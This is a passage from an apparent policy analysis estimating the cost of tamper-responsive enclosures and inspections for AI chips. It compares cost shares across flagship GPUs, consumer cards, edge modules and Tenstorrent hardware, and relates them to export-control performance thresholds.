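The price per chip has little meaning when nobody can buy or use the chip alone. Groq said in 2025 that it did not sell individual servers, cards or chips. Nvidia lists 500 MB of fast memory for the successor to Groq's chip, so holding a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each would take at least 140 of them. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* describes trays of eight chips and racks of up to 256. Buyers decide based on the price of the tray or rack, so P should be that price, although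 Nvidia does not appear to have published one.

This stops being true once the manufacturer also sells the chip in a smaller product. Tenstorrent's *Cards* lists a card with one Blackhole chip for $999. The card is about 27 × 11 × 4 cm, the size used in the original parts list, so a tamper-responsive enclosure would cost $238, or 24% of the price. Tenstorrent says a version that can link to other cards cost $1,399 at its launch in 2025, so the enclosure would be 17% of that price. Relative to their price, chips of this family are therefore fairly cheap to enclose in a server but expensive to enclose on a card.

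Someone who wanted 32 chips could buy linkable cards for about $45,000 at the launch price, plus host computers and cables. On paper, the cards would provide 21 petaflops in Tenstorrent's own number format, compared with 23 for the $160,000 server. An estimate based only on the server would therefore understate the burden on people who buy the cards. The estimate should instead take the smallest product that a customer can buy and use independently, and divide the cost of all the enclosures it needs by its price.

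### A rule for choosing the boundary

A designer can start with the smallest unit that technicians already replace whole, such as a plug-in card or a server tray. A larger enclosure is worth considering if

saving on parts per chip > p × T × extra cost per failure

where the extra cost per failure is how much more a repair costs with the larger enclosure. In the Tenstorrent server, moving from single-chip to tray enclosures saves $49 per chip. At 3% a year over four years, there are 0.12 failures per chip. If every repair requires a new casing, each one costs $1,144 more with a tray enclosure, or $137 per chip on average, so single-chip enclosures are cheaper. If the casings are reusable, the extra cost disappears and the tray is cheaper. The designer should also count encryption, which favours the larger boundary, and the greater reward for a break-in, which favours the smaller one.

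Whether to plan for repairs depends on the price of the chip. A supervised repair starts to pay at roughly $2,000 per chip. Above that price, the enclosure should be easy to open and reseal. Below it, it makes more sense to seal many chips together, use software to work around failures, and replace the whole board when too few working chips remain. This requires a network that still functions when a chip fails. If a single failure stops the entire board, up to five chips can share a sealed enclosure for four years before the expected loss exceeds 5%, assuming a yearly failure rate of 0.5%, but only two can if the rate is 1%.

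## Budgeting for inspections and false alarms

A seal deters cheating only if an inspector is likely to discover that it has been broken, however many chips the enclosure holds. The cost of an enclosure should therefore include the cost of inspecting it, which is I in the formula.

Iran's nuclear programme shows that a seal, intact or broken, provides no evidence until someone inspects it. The IAEA (2026) noted in a board resolution that its inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year. Kelly (2026) reports in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that the first goal of any new visit would be to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

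### What a check involves

The IAEA says its traditional seal is a metal device no larger than a coin, and that inspectors replace it at each inspection and take the old one back to headquarters for examination. Nuclear Engineering International calls the cost of this practice substantial. A newer seal of aluminium and polycarbonate has a unique etched pattern that inspectors can verify on the spot.

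An inspector of AI hardware would want the newer kind. The inspector would find each unit by its serial number, compare its seals with the reference pictures, and look over the casing for cuts or repairs. If this takes five minutes per unit, one inspector can check about 100 units a day in a data centre.

An enclosure that monitors itself can send signed reports in place of some inspection visits. The inspectorate's computer could query every unit daily at very little cost, and any missing report would need an explanation. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that devices log when they were switched off, because an owner would probably cut the power before tampering. The nuclear agency already collects much of its data remotely, and the number of facilities it monitors this way rose from 148 in 2021 to 165 in 2023. But remote reports can't replace visits entirely, because an owner who had extracted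 the signing key could forge them.

Guarding a whole room is another way to save work. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a laser curtain that detects anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask of nuclear material. Five facilities had one by the end of 2024. The method would be harder to use in a data centre, where technicians come and go all the time and someone would have to review each entry.

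### The price of a day in the field

The IAEA doesn't appear to publish the cost of checking one seal, but its total safeguards funding gives a rough upper limit on the cost of an inspector's day. In 2023, it had €190 million for safeguards, including €28 million from outside its regular budget, and its staff spent 14,302 days in the field. That is about €13,300 per day in the field, or $16,000 at the exchange rate used earlier.

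The agency also verified 26,000 seals that year, fewer than two per field day, because its inspectors have many other tasks. The $16,000 also pays for satellite images, laboratory work and analysis at headquarters. An inspector who only checked seals on accelerators would cost much less, perhaps $2,000 a day including travel. The estimates below use $16,000, so they are more likely to be too high than too low.

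### How many units to check

Inspectors don't have to check every unit. Suppose that the owner has altered a fraction f of them. A unit picked at random is intact with probability 1 − f, and n units picked at random are all intact with probability (1 − f)^n. To find at least one altered unit with confidence c, the inspector needs that probability to be no more than 1 − c, which gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f)

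rounded up to a whole number.

| Share of units altered (f) | Checks for 95% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, the number of checks needed, n, is roughly 3 divided by f, the share to be detected. Detecting a share ten times smaller takes about ten times as many checks, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

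The same reasoning applies in the factory, where Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on one finished device in every 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the factory would have a 63% chance of testing at least one. (They label the formula in a footnote as the chance of testing none, but the 63% is right.) Raising the chance to 95% would mean testing three devices in every 1,000.

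How often to repeat the checks depends on how much harm an owner could do between them. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of enough for a weapon within one month. A broken seal on an accelerator stays broken, so an owner who keeps using altered units has to escape detection in every round. If the inspector can accept a delay of up to a year, 75 checks a quarter give the same 95% confidence as 299 checks at once. Detection within one quarter costs more, because each round then needs all 299 checks.

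### When the formula gives the wrong number

The formula assumes random selection, a large population and a check that never misses. Random selection is the easiest of these conditions to break. If the owner knows which units the inspector will choose, he can alter the others with no chance of discovery. The inspector therefore needs a complete list to choose from, which is one reason Aarne and Petrie want a registry of who owns each chip and preferably where it is. A unit the owner can't produce has to count as a possible violation, because otherwise he could hide the altered ones.

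Choosing sites instead of units also violates the condition. If there are 100 data centres of equal size and every altered unit is in one of them, an inspector who visits three sites at random has only a 3% chance of visiting the one with the altered units. Checking 100 units at each site would still bring the total to 300 checks, one more than the formula requires for f = 1%.

The formula overestimates the checks needed in a small population, because each check leaves fewer units that could be the altered ones. With 10 altered units among 1,000, the inspector needs 258 checks instead of 299. With one among 100, the inspector needs 95, but the formula still gives 299, which is more than the number of units.

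If a check catches an altered unit only with probability d, the sample must be larger, and d × f replaces f in the formula. A check that catches half of the altered units would need 598 samples for f = 1%. This works only if the misses are random. An owner who has found a way to open the casing without leaving a visible trace will use it on every unit, so d is zero and a larger sample will not help. Some of the sampled enclosures should therefore go to a laboratory for closer examination.

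### Why small chips need no larger sample

In the formula, the number of inspections depends on the share of units that are altered, not the total number of units, so cheap chips don't need more inspections just because there are more of them. For example, 100,000 flagship accelerators have the same total computing power as 10 million small chips that each have a hundredth of a flagship's power. Diverting 1% of that total means altering 1,000 flagships or 100,000 small chips, and in both cases 299 random checks give 95% confidence of finding at least one altered unit.

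This holds when the units in each stock are equal and the rule concerns a share of the total. In a mixed stock, an owner would alter the most powerful units first, since he would need fewer of them. The inspector can correct for this by selecting each unit with a probability proportional to its computing power. If the rule concerns a fixed amount of computing power, the sample has to grow with the stock. The power of 1,000 flagships is 1% of a stock of 100,000 but 0.1% of a stock of a million, so the number of checks rises from 299 to 2,995.

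The difference between large and small chips is how easily inspectors can reach them. Three inspectors could check 299 units in a data centre in one day, and a team of ten could check nearly 3,000 in three days. If the units are in homes, shops and vehicles, an inspector might reach five a day, so checking 299 would take 60 days of work. Visiting all 10 million units would take two million field days, or about 140 years of the nuclear agency's present effort. Inspectors would also need a legal right to enter private homes, and many owners would be out.

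Lost devices are a more basic problem. Aarne and Petrie want owners to dispose of failed devices verifiably, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. A data centre could do this. But if owners of small devices lose, resell or throw away 2% of them a year without telling anyone, about six of the 299 units in a sample would be missing for innocent reasons after the first year. That is twice the 1% diversion rate the inspector is trying to detect. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the losses but would not show where the devices went.

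### False alarms

False alarms increase with the number of units. If one enclosure in 10,000 raises a false alarm each year, 100,000 units produce 10 a year and 10 million produce 1,000. At five visits a day, following up 1,000 alarms from scattered devices would take 200 field days a year.

The false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and a demanding one. The IAEA reports that its electronic seals, cameras and other field systems exceeded 99.9% availability, which it defines as one minus the number of failures per use. Availability differs from a false-alarm rate because it includes failures that raise no alarm, and because it is measured per use rather than per year. Still, the IAEA's figure allows up to one failure in 1,000 uses, even with spare components and preventive maintenance, which cheap devices in cars and kitchens wouldn't get.

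Constant monitoring makes a low false-alarm rate harder to achieve. A circuit that measures its mesh once a second takes about 31.5 million measurements a year. Suppose one in 1,000 looks suspicious by chance, and the alarm goes off only after several suspicious measurements in a row. If the errors are independent, requiring three in a row gives a false-alarm rate of about 3% a year, and requiring four reduces it to about 0.003%. In practice the errors aren't independent, since a hot afternoon can disturb thousands of measurements in a row. Requiring more measurements also gives an attacker more time before the alarm goes off.

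The inspectorate could detect large-scale tampering by investigating a random sample of alarms, but an owner whose device has locked itself needs that particular alarm resolved. If the enclosure permanently disables the accelerator, h should include the loss from false alarms. At one false alarm per 10,000 devices a year over three years, with half the accelerator's value left on average, that loss is 0.015% of the price. At one per 100 devices a year, it is 1.5%.

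### Inspection cost per unit

The following table converts these costs into I, assuming one accelerator per enclosure, three years of service, 299 checks every quarter and $16,000 per field day. Following up an alarm in a data centre costs $1,000, the same as a supervised repair. For a scattered device it costs $3,200, a fifth of the cost of a field day. The registry and the remote reports cost an assumed $1 per unit per year. Each stock is worth $4 billion, at $40,000 per unit for the expensive chips and $400 for the cheap ones.

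| | Data centres | Scattered devices |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Field days per round of checks | 3 | 60 |
| Cost of 12 rounds | $576,000 | $11.5 million |
| False alarms in three years | 30 | 3,000 |
| Cost of following them up | $30,000 | $9.6 million |
| Checks, per unit | $5.76 | $1.15 |
| False alarms, per unit | $0.30 | $0.96 |
| Registry and reports, per unit | $3.00 | $3.00 |
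| **I, per unit** | **$9.06** | **$5.11** |
| Share of the unit's price | 0.02% | 1.3% |

Scattered devices cost less per unit to inspect, because the cost of the sample is spread over so many of them. As a share of the device's price, however, the cost is more than 50 times as high. The largest expense for scattered devices is the registry, since sampling can't reduce the cost of keeping a record for every device.

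The false-alarm rate could change this result more than any other assumption. At one alarm in 100 units a year, the cost of following up alarms would rise to $30 per unit in data centres and $96 per unit for scattered devices, which is 24% of their $400 price. No one would spend $3,200 following up an alarm on a scattered device worth $200 on average. The owner could instead post it to the inspectors and buy another. Each alarm would then cost $220, including $20 for postage, and the cost per unit would fall to $6.60. The inspectors would still have to examine at least a sample of the returned devices, because otherwise a cheat could pass off a real breach as a false alarm.

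The data-centre estimate is also low because it treats all 100,000 accelerators as one population, which might suit a treaty between two states. A regulator that licenses individual companies needs a separate conclusion about each one, and must sample nearly as many accelerators from a small owner as from a large one. The table shows the cost of quarterly checks alone, with the same 1% target and 95% confidence.

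| Accelerators owned | Checks per round | Field days per round | Cost per accelerator over three years | Share of $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 294 | 3 | $58 | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 258 | 3 | $576 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 95 | 1 | $1,920 | 4.8% |

For the owner of 100 accelerators, inspections would cost about eight times as much as the parts and assembly of a $238 enclosure. At $2,000 per field day, that would fall to $240 per accelerator, about the same as the enclosure. The regulator could also cut costs by visiting small owners once a year instead of every quarter, or by aiming to detect tampering only when it affects a larger share of units. A 1% target means finding a single altered unit among 100, and a company could do little frontier training on one accelerator.

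## Comparing the cost across classes of AI hardware

The cost share for each class of hardware combines the estimates for parts, fixed costs, inspections and losses. The prices need dates because a shortage of memory chips raised many of them during 2026.

### Products and prices in late 2026

Nvidia publishes no list price for its flagship accelerators. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the GB300 sells for $38,000 to $49,000, not including the accelerator's share of the server. The comparison below uses $43,000. The next generation, Rubin, is already in production, and Tom's Hardware reports that Morgan Stanley expects large cloud companies to pay $55,000 for each Rubin GPU. Fortune (2026) reports that many Nvidia servers shipped in early 2027 will cost over 15% more. Using $43,000 is therefore more likely to overstate than understate the enclosure's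 share of a new flagship's price.

*NVIDIA B300 GPU Price and Buying Guide for Enterprises*, from the hosting company Cyfuture Cloud, lists the B300, the chip in the GB300, at 1,400 W. This is consistent with Nvidia's figure of 14 kW for a complete server with eight B300s, which comes to 1,750 W per GPU, including processors and fans.

A production run of one million is a cautious assumption for a flagship enclosure, because flagships sell in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $32 billion on the GB300 in the last quarter of 2025, which is about 740,000 accelerators at $43,000 each. Google shipped about 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

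Prices have risen most erratically for consumer graphics cards. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, costs at least $5,000 in America according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, and Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* gives a median of $4,700 for August 2026. At the other end of the range, the lowest American price for an RTX 5050 rose from $310 to $420 in a month, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

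Nvidia does publish prices for its Jetson modules, which are small edge computers for robots and cameras. In July 2026, it raised the price for orders of at least 1,000 from $599 to $999 for the Orin NX with 16 GB of memory, and from $299 to $399 for the Orin Nano with 8 GB (ServerNews' *NVIDIA повысила цены на модули Jetson* reproduces the price list). Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* reports that Nvidia gave no reason and observers blame memory costs and supply constraints. Nvidia rates the Orin NX at 10 to 25 W and up to 100 trillion operations per second.

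The many-chip example is one tray from Tenstorrent's Galaxy server, which holds eight chips and accounts for $40,000 of the server's list price. The data-centre inference card is hypothetical, with an assumed price of $2,500. A reader with a quote for a real card can rescale the result, because doubling the price halves every part of the cost share except h, the losses that grow with the price.

| Product | Price | Power | Casing surface | Units per enclosure design | Performance (H100 = 1) |
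|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship: Nvidia GB300 | $43,000 | 1,400 W | 900 cm² | 1 million | 3.9 |
| Inference card (illustrative) | $2,500 | 75 W | 334 cm² | 50,000 | 0.12 |
| Many-chip board: Tenstorrent tray | $40,000 | 2,800 W | 6,190 cm² | 5,000 | 2.9 |
| Consumer GPU: RTX 5090 | $5,000 | 575 W | 900 cm² | 50,000 | 0.42 |
| Consumer GPU: RTX 5050 | $420 | 130 W | 688 cm² | 50,000 | 0.053 |
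| Edge: Jetson Orin NX | $999 | 10–25 W | 94 cm² | 500,000 | 0.025 |

The casing sizes and production runs are assumptions. So are the power and performance of the inference card and the two graphics cards, though the graphics-card figures should be close to the real ones. The assumed runs are short for graphics cards, because several companies build different boards around the same chip, and longer for a Jetson module, because one module goes into many products.

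The last column compares each product's performance with an H100's. On Epoch AI's measure, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, a $43,000 GB300 delivers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as a $26,000 H100, so it has the performance of about 3.9 H100s. The same data imply that an H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the column divides the other products' ratings by that number. The Jetson's rating is halved first, on the assumption that Nvidia's headline figure includes the speedup from skipping zeros.

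### Three sets of assumptions

All three cases below use a tamper-responsive enclosure, as a binding commitment requires, and assume three years of service. The central cost of parts and assembly comes from the earlier formulas:

- The GB300 costs $478 to enclose, including a closed cooling loop and openings for fast connections.
- The inference card costs $170.
- The Tenstorrent tray costs $1,365, shared by eight chips.
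- The RTX 5090 costs $278, including an assumed $40 for two screened air openings.
- The RTX 5050 costs $213.
- The Jetson module costs $141.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts and assembly | 25% less than central | As listed above | Twice central |
| Fixed cost per enclosure | Half of central | $20 for the GB300, $102 for the tray, $3 for the Jetson, $12 for the rest | Ten times central |
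| Inspections in a data centre | $9 | $9 | $58 |
| Inspections elsewhere | $5 | $5 | $11 |
| Yearly fault rate | 0.8% | 3% | 3% |
| Faults that a repair could have fixed | One in four | One in four | All |
| Encryption and slowdown, data centres only | None | 0.5% of the price | 4% of the price |

The fixed costs are based on a separate $20 million design for the GB300 and a shared design that every other product adapts for $500,000, plus $2 per unit toward the shared work. As before, a fault costs the owner half the product's price on average.

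Repairs have to be treated differently for the tray, because any of its eight chips can fail inside the same enclosure. In the low and central cases, the casing is reusable and each supervised repair costs $760. In the high case, the casing isn't reusable, so the owner leaves dead chips in place and loses their remaining value.

### The flagship and the edge module line by line

The calculation for the GB300 and the Jetson Orin NX uses the same steps with different inputs.

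| Cost per accelerator, central case | GB300 | Jetson Orin NX |
|---|---|---|
| Basic enclosure | $238 | $130 + 94 × $0.12 = $141 |
| Connectors, board layers and pipe fittings | $130 | – |
| Closed loop instead of screened fittings | $110 | – |
| Fixed cost | $20 million / 1 million = $20 | $2 + $500,000 / 500,000 = $3 |
| Inspections over three years | $9 | $5 |
| **Subtotal, dollar costs** | **$507** | **$149** |
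| Lost repairs, 0.75% × 3 × 50% of the price | $484 | $11 |
| Encryption, 0.5% of the price | $215 | – |
| **Total** | **$1,206** | **$160** |
| **Cost share** | **2.8%** | **16.0%** |

The GB300 enclosure costs over seven times as much as the Jetson enclosure, but the GB300 itself costs 43 times as much as the Jetson. The enclosure's cost as a share of the accelerator's price is therefore less than a fifth as large for the GB300. Lost repairs and encryption account for $699 of the GB300 enclosure's $1,206 total, whereas parts and assembly account for $141 of the Jetson enclosure's $160. Nearly all of that $141 is for things that cost no less when the casing is smaller, such as the battery, the monitoring circuit and the labour.

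In the central case, the enclosure's cost on the GB300 is above the 1–2% at which Petrie and Aarne suspect extra cost becomes a burden in typical scenarios, but below the 5% they give for hardware that must satisfy regulations. The rest of that 5% would have to cover the guarantee processor.

### The cost share of each product

The following table adds the other products and the cheaper Jetson module, the Orin Nano, which is assumed to need the same enclosure as the Orin NX.

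| Product | Price | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | $43,000 | 1.2% | 2.8% | 11% |
| Tenstorrent tray | $40,000 | 3.1% | 5.6% | 18% |
| RTX 5090 | $5,000 | 4.7% | 7.0% | 18% |
| Inference card | $2,500 | 6.0% | 9.3% | 29% |
| Jetson Orin NX | $999 | 12% | 16% | 37% |
| RTX 5050 | $420 | 41% | 56% | 137% |
| Jetson Orin Nano | $399 | 28% | 38% | 85% |

Price explains most of the ranking, and size explains some of the rest. The RTX 5050 and the Orin Nano cost about the same, but the graphics card has roughly seven times as much surface to cover and a shorter production run. The tray costs nearly as much as the GB300, but its enclosure takes up twice as large a share of the hardware's price because the casing is far larger and holds more chips that can fail.

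Hardware class is a poor predictor of an enclosure's cost share. The share is eight times as high for the RTX 5050 as for the RTX 5090, although both are consumer GPUs. Edge hardware varies just as much. Nvidia's most expensive Jetson module, the T5000, costs $4,999. If it needed a 12 × 10 × 3 cm casing, the enclosure would cost $175 in parts and assembly, and the central cost share would be 4.8%, lower than for the inference card or even the Tenstorrent tray.

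Market prices can also greatly change an enclosure's cost relative to the product's price, even if the enclosure stays the same. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) reports that the cheapest RTX 5090 in Germany cost over €5,200 in September, against an official price of €2,099. The dollar costs of its enclosure, $295 or about €246, are 4.7% of the September price and 11.7% of the official one. If the memory shortage ends and prices fall, a mandate that looked affordable in late 2026 could cost more than twice as much relative to the card's price.

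A flagship's price depends on what the buyer has to buy with it. Tom's Hardware puts a rack of 72 GB300s at about $4 million, or $56,000 per GPU, which makes the $507 in dollar costs 0.9% of the price instead of 1.2%. Reuters found that a B300 server costs around $550,000 in the United States and nearly twice as much in China, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026). With eight GPUs per server, $507 would be 0.7% of the price per GPU in the United States and 0.4% in China.

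The enclosure's low share of the flagship's price also depends on Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the B200, the GB300's predecessor, costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000. A $507 enclosure would add 8% to that production cost, which Nvidia could absorb without raising its price. A company selling a $400 device at a thin margin could not absorb $149, so it would have to raise its price or stop selling the device. If competition forced flagship prices down towards production cost, the same enclosure would make up a larger share of the price.

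### The lowest price that fits a budget

The table gives the lowest accelerator price at which an enclosure fits each budget, ignoring h.

| Enclosure cost | 2% budget | 5% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $2,500 | $1,000 | $250 |
| $200 | $10,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |

If an enclosure can cost at most 5% of the hardware's price, a $200 enclosure is within the limit for the RTX 5090 but not for the inference card. Even a $1,000 enclosure is within the limit for the GB300, so its parts could cost considerably more than estimated without exceeding it. The limit is $50 for the Orin NX and $20 for the Orin Nano.

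The losses in h matter most when the budget is tight. At a budget of 2% of the chip's price, a $200 enclosure fits only on chips that cost at least $10,000. If h is 1.6%, that minimum rises to $50,000, because only 0.4% of the price is left to pay for the enclosure. The same losses raise the minimum from $4,000 to about $5,900 at a 5% budget, and from $1,000 to about $1,090 at 20%. A regulator that wants to keep the total cost under 2% therefore has more to gain from allowing repairs than from finding a cheaper mesh.

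Tamper-evident enclosures would not have been cheap relative to flagship chips in 2016, though they are commonly described that way now. Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A $507 enclosure would have been 8.9% of the 2016 price and 1.5% of the 2022 price.

### Cost per unit of computing performance

A buyer compares the cost of the enclosure with the price of the hardware, but a regulator that wants to cover a certain amount of computing power might instead ask how much it costs to enclose that amount. The table therefore divides the central dollar costs, without h, by each product's performance.

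| Product | Enclosure cost | Enclosure cost per H100 of performance | Hardware price per H100 of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | $507 | $130 | $11,000 |
| Tenstorrent tray | $1,476 | $510 | $14,000 |
| RTX 5090 | $295 | $700 | $12,000 |
| Inference card | $191 | $1,600 | $21,000 |
| RTX 5050 | $230 | $4,300 | $7,900 |
| Jetson Orin NX | $149 | $6,000 | $40,000 |

Enclosing a given amount of performance costs 45 times as much with Jetson modules as with GB300s, though an enclosure's dollar cost is only about 13 times as large a share of the price for a Jetson as for a GB300. Matching the performance of 1,000 H100s would take 40,000 Jetson modules, and enclosing them would cost about $6 million, compared with about $130,000 for GB300s.

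The two measures are linked by a simple identity:

enclosure cost / performance = (enclosure cost / price) × (price / performance)

The rankings therefore differ when one product costs more than another for the same performance. The RTX 5050 and the Orin NX change places because the RTX 5050 offers about five times as much performance per dollar, although its enclosure costs a much larger share of its price. Buyers of the Orin NX pay partly for its small size and low power, which this measure doesn't include.

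Nvidia's H20, a version of its flagship chip weakened to meet American export rules for China, is a more extreme example. It sold for about $11,400 in 2025 and, on Epoch AI's figures, had 0.32 times the performance per dollar of an H100 and about 14% of its total performance. If the H20 needed the same $507 enclosure as a GB300, the enclosure would cost 4.4% of the chip's price, a smaller share than for an RTX 5090. But it would cost about $3,600 per H100-equivalent of performance, five times as much as for an RTX 5090.

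Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e provides 5.88 times an H100's performance per dollar, so TPU hardware that matches one H100 costs Google about $4,400. If enclosing that hardware cost $507, it would add 11.5% to the hardware's cost, while the same expense would add 2.0% to the cost of an H100. The TPU's percentage is higher mainly because Google designs the chip and pays its manufacturing partners close to the production cost, while H100 buyers pay Nvidia's margin. A mandate that exempted hardware when enclosing it would add more than a certain percentage to its cost could therefore exempt the TPU and cover the H100, although enclosing either would cost the same per unit of performance.

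Over time, an enclosure's cost per unit of chip performance falls much faster than its share of the chip's price. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's 2016 flagship and performs about 200 times as many operations. If an enclosure cost the same dollar amount for both chips, its share of the price would be about 5.5 times smaller for the GB300, and its cost per operation about 200 times smaller.

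All these comparisons use theoretical peak performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance can differ, and the speed of memory and of the links between chips matters a great deal for many tasks. Forty thousand Jetson modules could not replace 1,000 H100s for training a frontier model, because they lack the fast links, so the cost per unit of useful performance would be even higher than $6,000 for that purpose. The comparison is more reasonable for running many small models separately.

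### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the central case as it was.

| Change | GB300 | RTX 5090 | Jetson Orin NX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 2.8% | 7.0% | 16.0% |
| One-tenth of the production volume | 3.2% | 9.2% | 18.7% |
| A repair could have fixed every fault | 6.2% | 10.4% | 19.4% |
| Twice the casing surface | 3.1% | 9.2% | 17.2% |
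| Mesh without a battery or self-disabling circuit | 2.4% | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| Seals only | 1.8% | 1.9% | 3.5% |

The level of protection matters most for the Jetson and the RTX 5090. Replacing the tamper-responsive enclosure with seals cuts the Jetson's cost share by more than three-quarters, to under 5%. The estimate leaves out the camera, which would be of little use in a vehicle or a home. Inspectors would still have to reach the devices, and seals don't stop an owner who leaves an agreement.

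For the GB300, repair losses affect the cost estimate most. Assuming that all faults are repairable, rather than a quarter of them, adds 3.4 percentage points to the estimate, which is more than the central estimate itself. Encrypting all traffic on the fast links would take 3% of computing power, compared with 0.5% for encrypting only the slower traffic, and would add another 2.5 points. Neither change depends much on the price of the casing, so research on cheaper meshes would do little to lower the cost for flagship chips. Better evidence on which faults technicians repair would narrow the estimate far more.

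Volume has a modest effect in the table because the central case assumes that makers share a design. Without a shared design, volume can be the main influence on cost. If a specialised module sold 5,000 units instead of 500,000, its fixed cost would rise from $3 to $102 per unit, and its cost share from 16% to 26%.

Doubling the casing's surface area also has little effect on the cost. The number of chips sharing an enclosure matters far more if one failed chip stops all the others and nobody may open the casing. In that case, the earlier formula for shared enclosures gives an expected loss of about 29% of the price over three years for eight chips, each with a 3% yearly failure rate. No other single assumption could change the estimate for expensive hardware as much.

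### Whether the common claim survives

In the central case, a tamper-responsive enclosure costs about 3% of the price of the flagship GB300, but between 16% and 56% of the price of the three cheapest products. Even in the low case, it costs at least 10% of the price of each of those three.

The cost share rises for flagships when the owner cannot repair them and the enclosure slows them down. In the high case, the GB300's cost share is 11%, about the same as the Orin NX's in the low case, and $3,655 of the cost comes from lost repairs, encryption and slower computing. The share also rises for small owners, from 2.8% to 7.2% if a regulator requires the same statistical confidence for a company with 100 GB300s as for a large one, because inspections would then cost $1,920 per accelerator instead of $9.

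Whether the claim holds for cheap chips depends on what the enclosure has to do. Seals for an Orin NX cost 3.5% of its price, about a third of the GB300's share in the high case. On the cheapest hardware, even seals are a noticeable expense, at about 7% of the price for the Orin Nano and 10% for the RTX 5050.

Mass production could weaken the claim further. The comparison with a $299 payment terminal suggested that it could bring the cost of a small, cool enclosure well below $141. If parts and assembly cost $40, the cost share would fall to 5.9% for the Orin NX and 13% for the Orin Nano. To reduce the Orin Nano's share to 5%, a manufacturer would have to make the whole tamper-responsive enclosure for about $7, with the fixed costs, inspections and lost repairs unchanged.

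## Deciding which hardware a mandate should cover

The cost share shows how an enclosure would affect a product's price, but a mandate also needs a written test for which products manufacturers must enclose. Lawmakers could base the test on a chip's performance, its price, its use in data centres, the size of the cluster it is part of or the identity of the buyer.

These tests can be applied at different times. A manufacturer knows a chip's performance before it leaves the factory, where fitting a mesh is easiest. The buyer, the use and the size of the cluster become clear only at the sale or later, and they can change when the owner resells the chip or rents it out. A licence requirement can be updated after such changes, but a mesh set in resin is hard to add to a board already running in a rack. A mandate that depends on use or cluster size would therefore have to rely on seals, which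 technicians can retrofit, or require factory-fitted enclosures on every product that might end up in a large cluster.

Price is too unstable and easy to manipulate to be a good test of which hardware to cover, even though it largely determines the enclosure's cost share. The RTX 5090 has sold in Germany for more than twice its official price, and Google doesn't sell most of its chips. A manufacturer could also lower a card's price and charge for the software instead. None of the rules and bills discussed below uses price.

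### Performance thresholds in American export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted AI chips by performance since October 2022. Its current measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100's TPP is about 16,000 (2,000 × 8). If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts.

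The strictest export class, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The density condition covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine to match a large one.

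The table gives an estimated TPP for each product compared earlier, calculated by multiplying its performance relative to an H100 by 16,000. These are not official classifications, and the Tenstorrent figures assume that the company's own number format counts as 8-bit.

| Product | Price | Estimated TPP | At least 4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | $43,000 | 62,000 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | $5,000 | 6,700 | Yes |
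| Tenstorrent chip in a Galaxy server | $5,000 | 5,800 | Yes |
| Tenstorrent linkable card | $1,399 | 5,200 | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | $11,400 | 2,200 | No |
| Inference card (illustrative) | $2,500 | 1,900 | No |
| RTX 5050 | $420 | 850 | No |
| Jetson Orin NX | $999 | 400 | No |

A mandate based on performance would cover quite different hardware from one based on price. The $11,400 H20 is below the main performance threshold, while a $1,399 card is above it. An enclosure mandate that copied this threshold would include the card, although a tamper-responsive enclosure would add 17% to its price.

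The export rules treat some consumer products more leniently. BIS's 2023 revision introduced an exemption for consumer chips and a notification requirement for some chips just below the restricted level, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The exemption ends at a TPP of 4,800, so the RTX 5090 is too powerful to qualify. Lawmakers make a similar distinction. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored an export bill that would require a licence above one threshold and ban sales to certain countries above a higher one. He said he would have no business interfering if the chips were only for Xbox games, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

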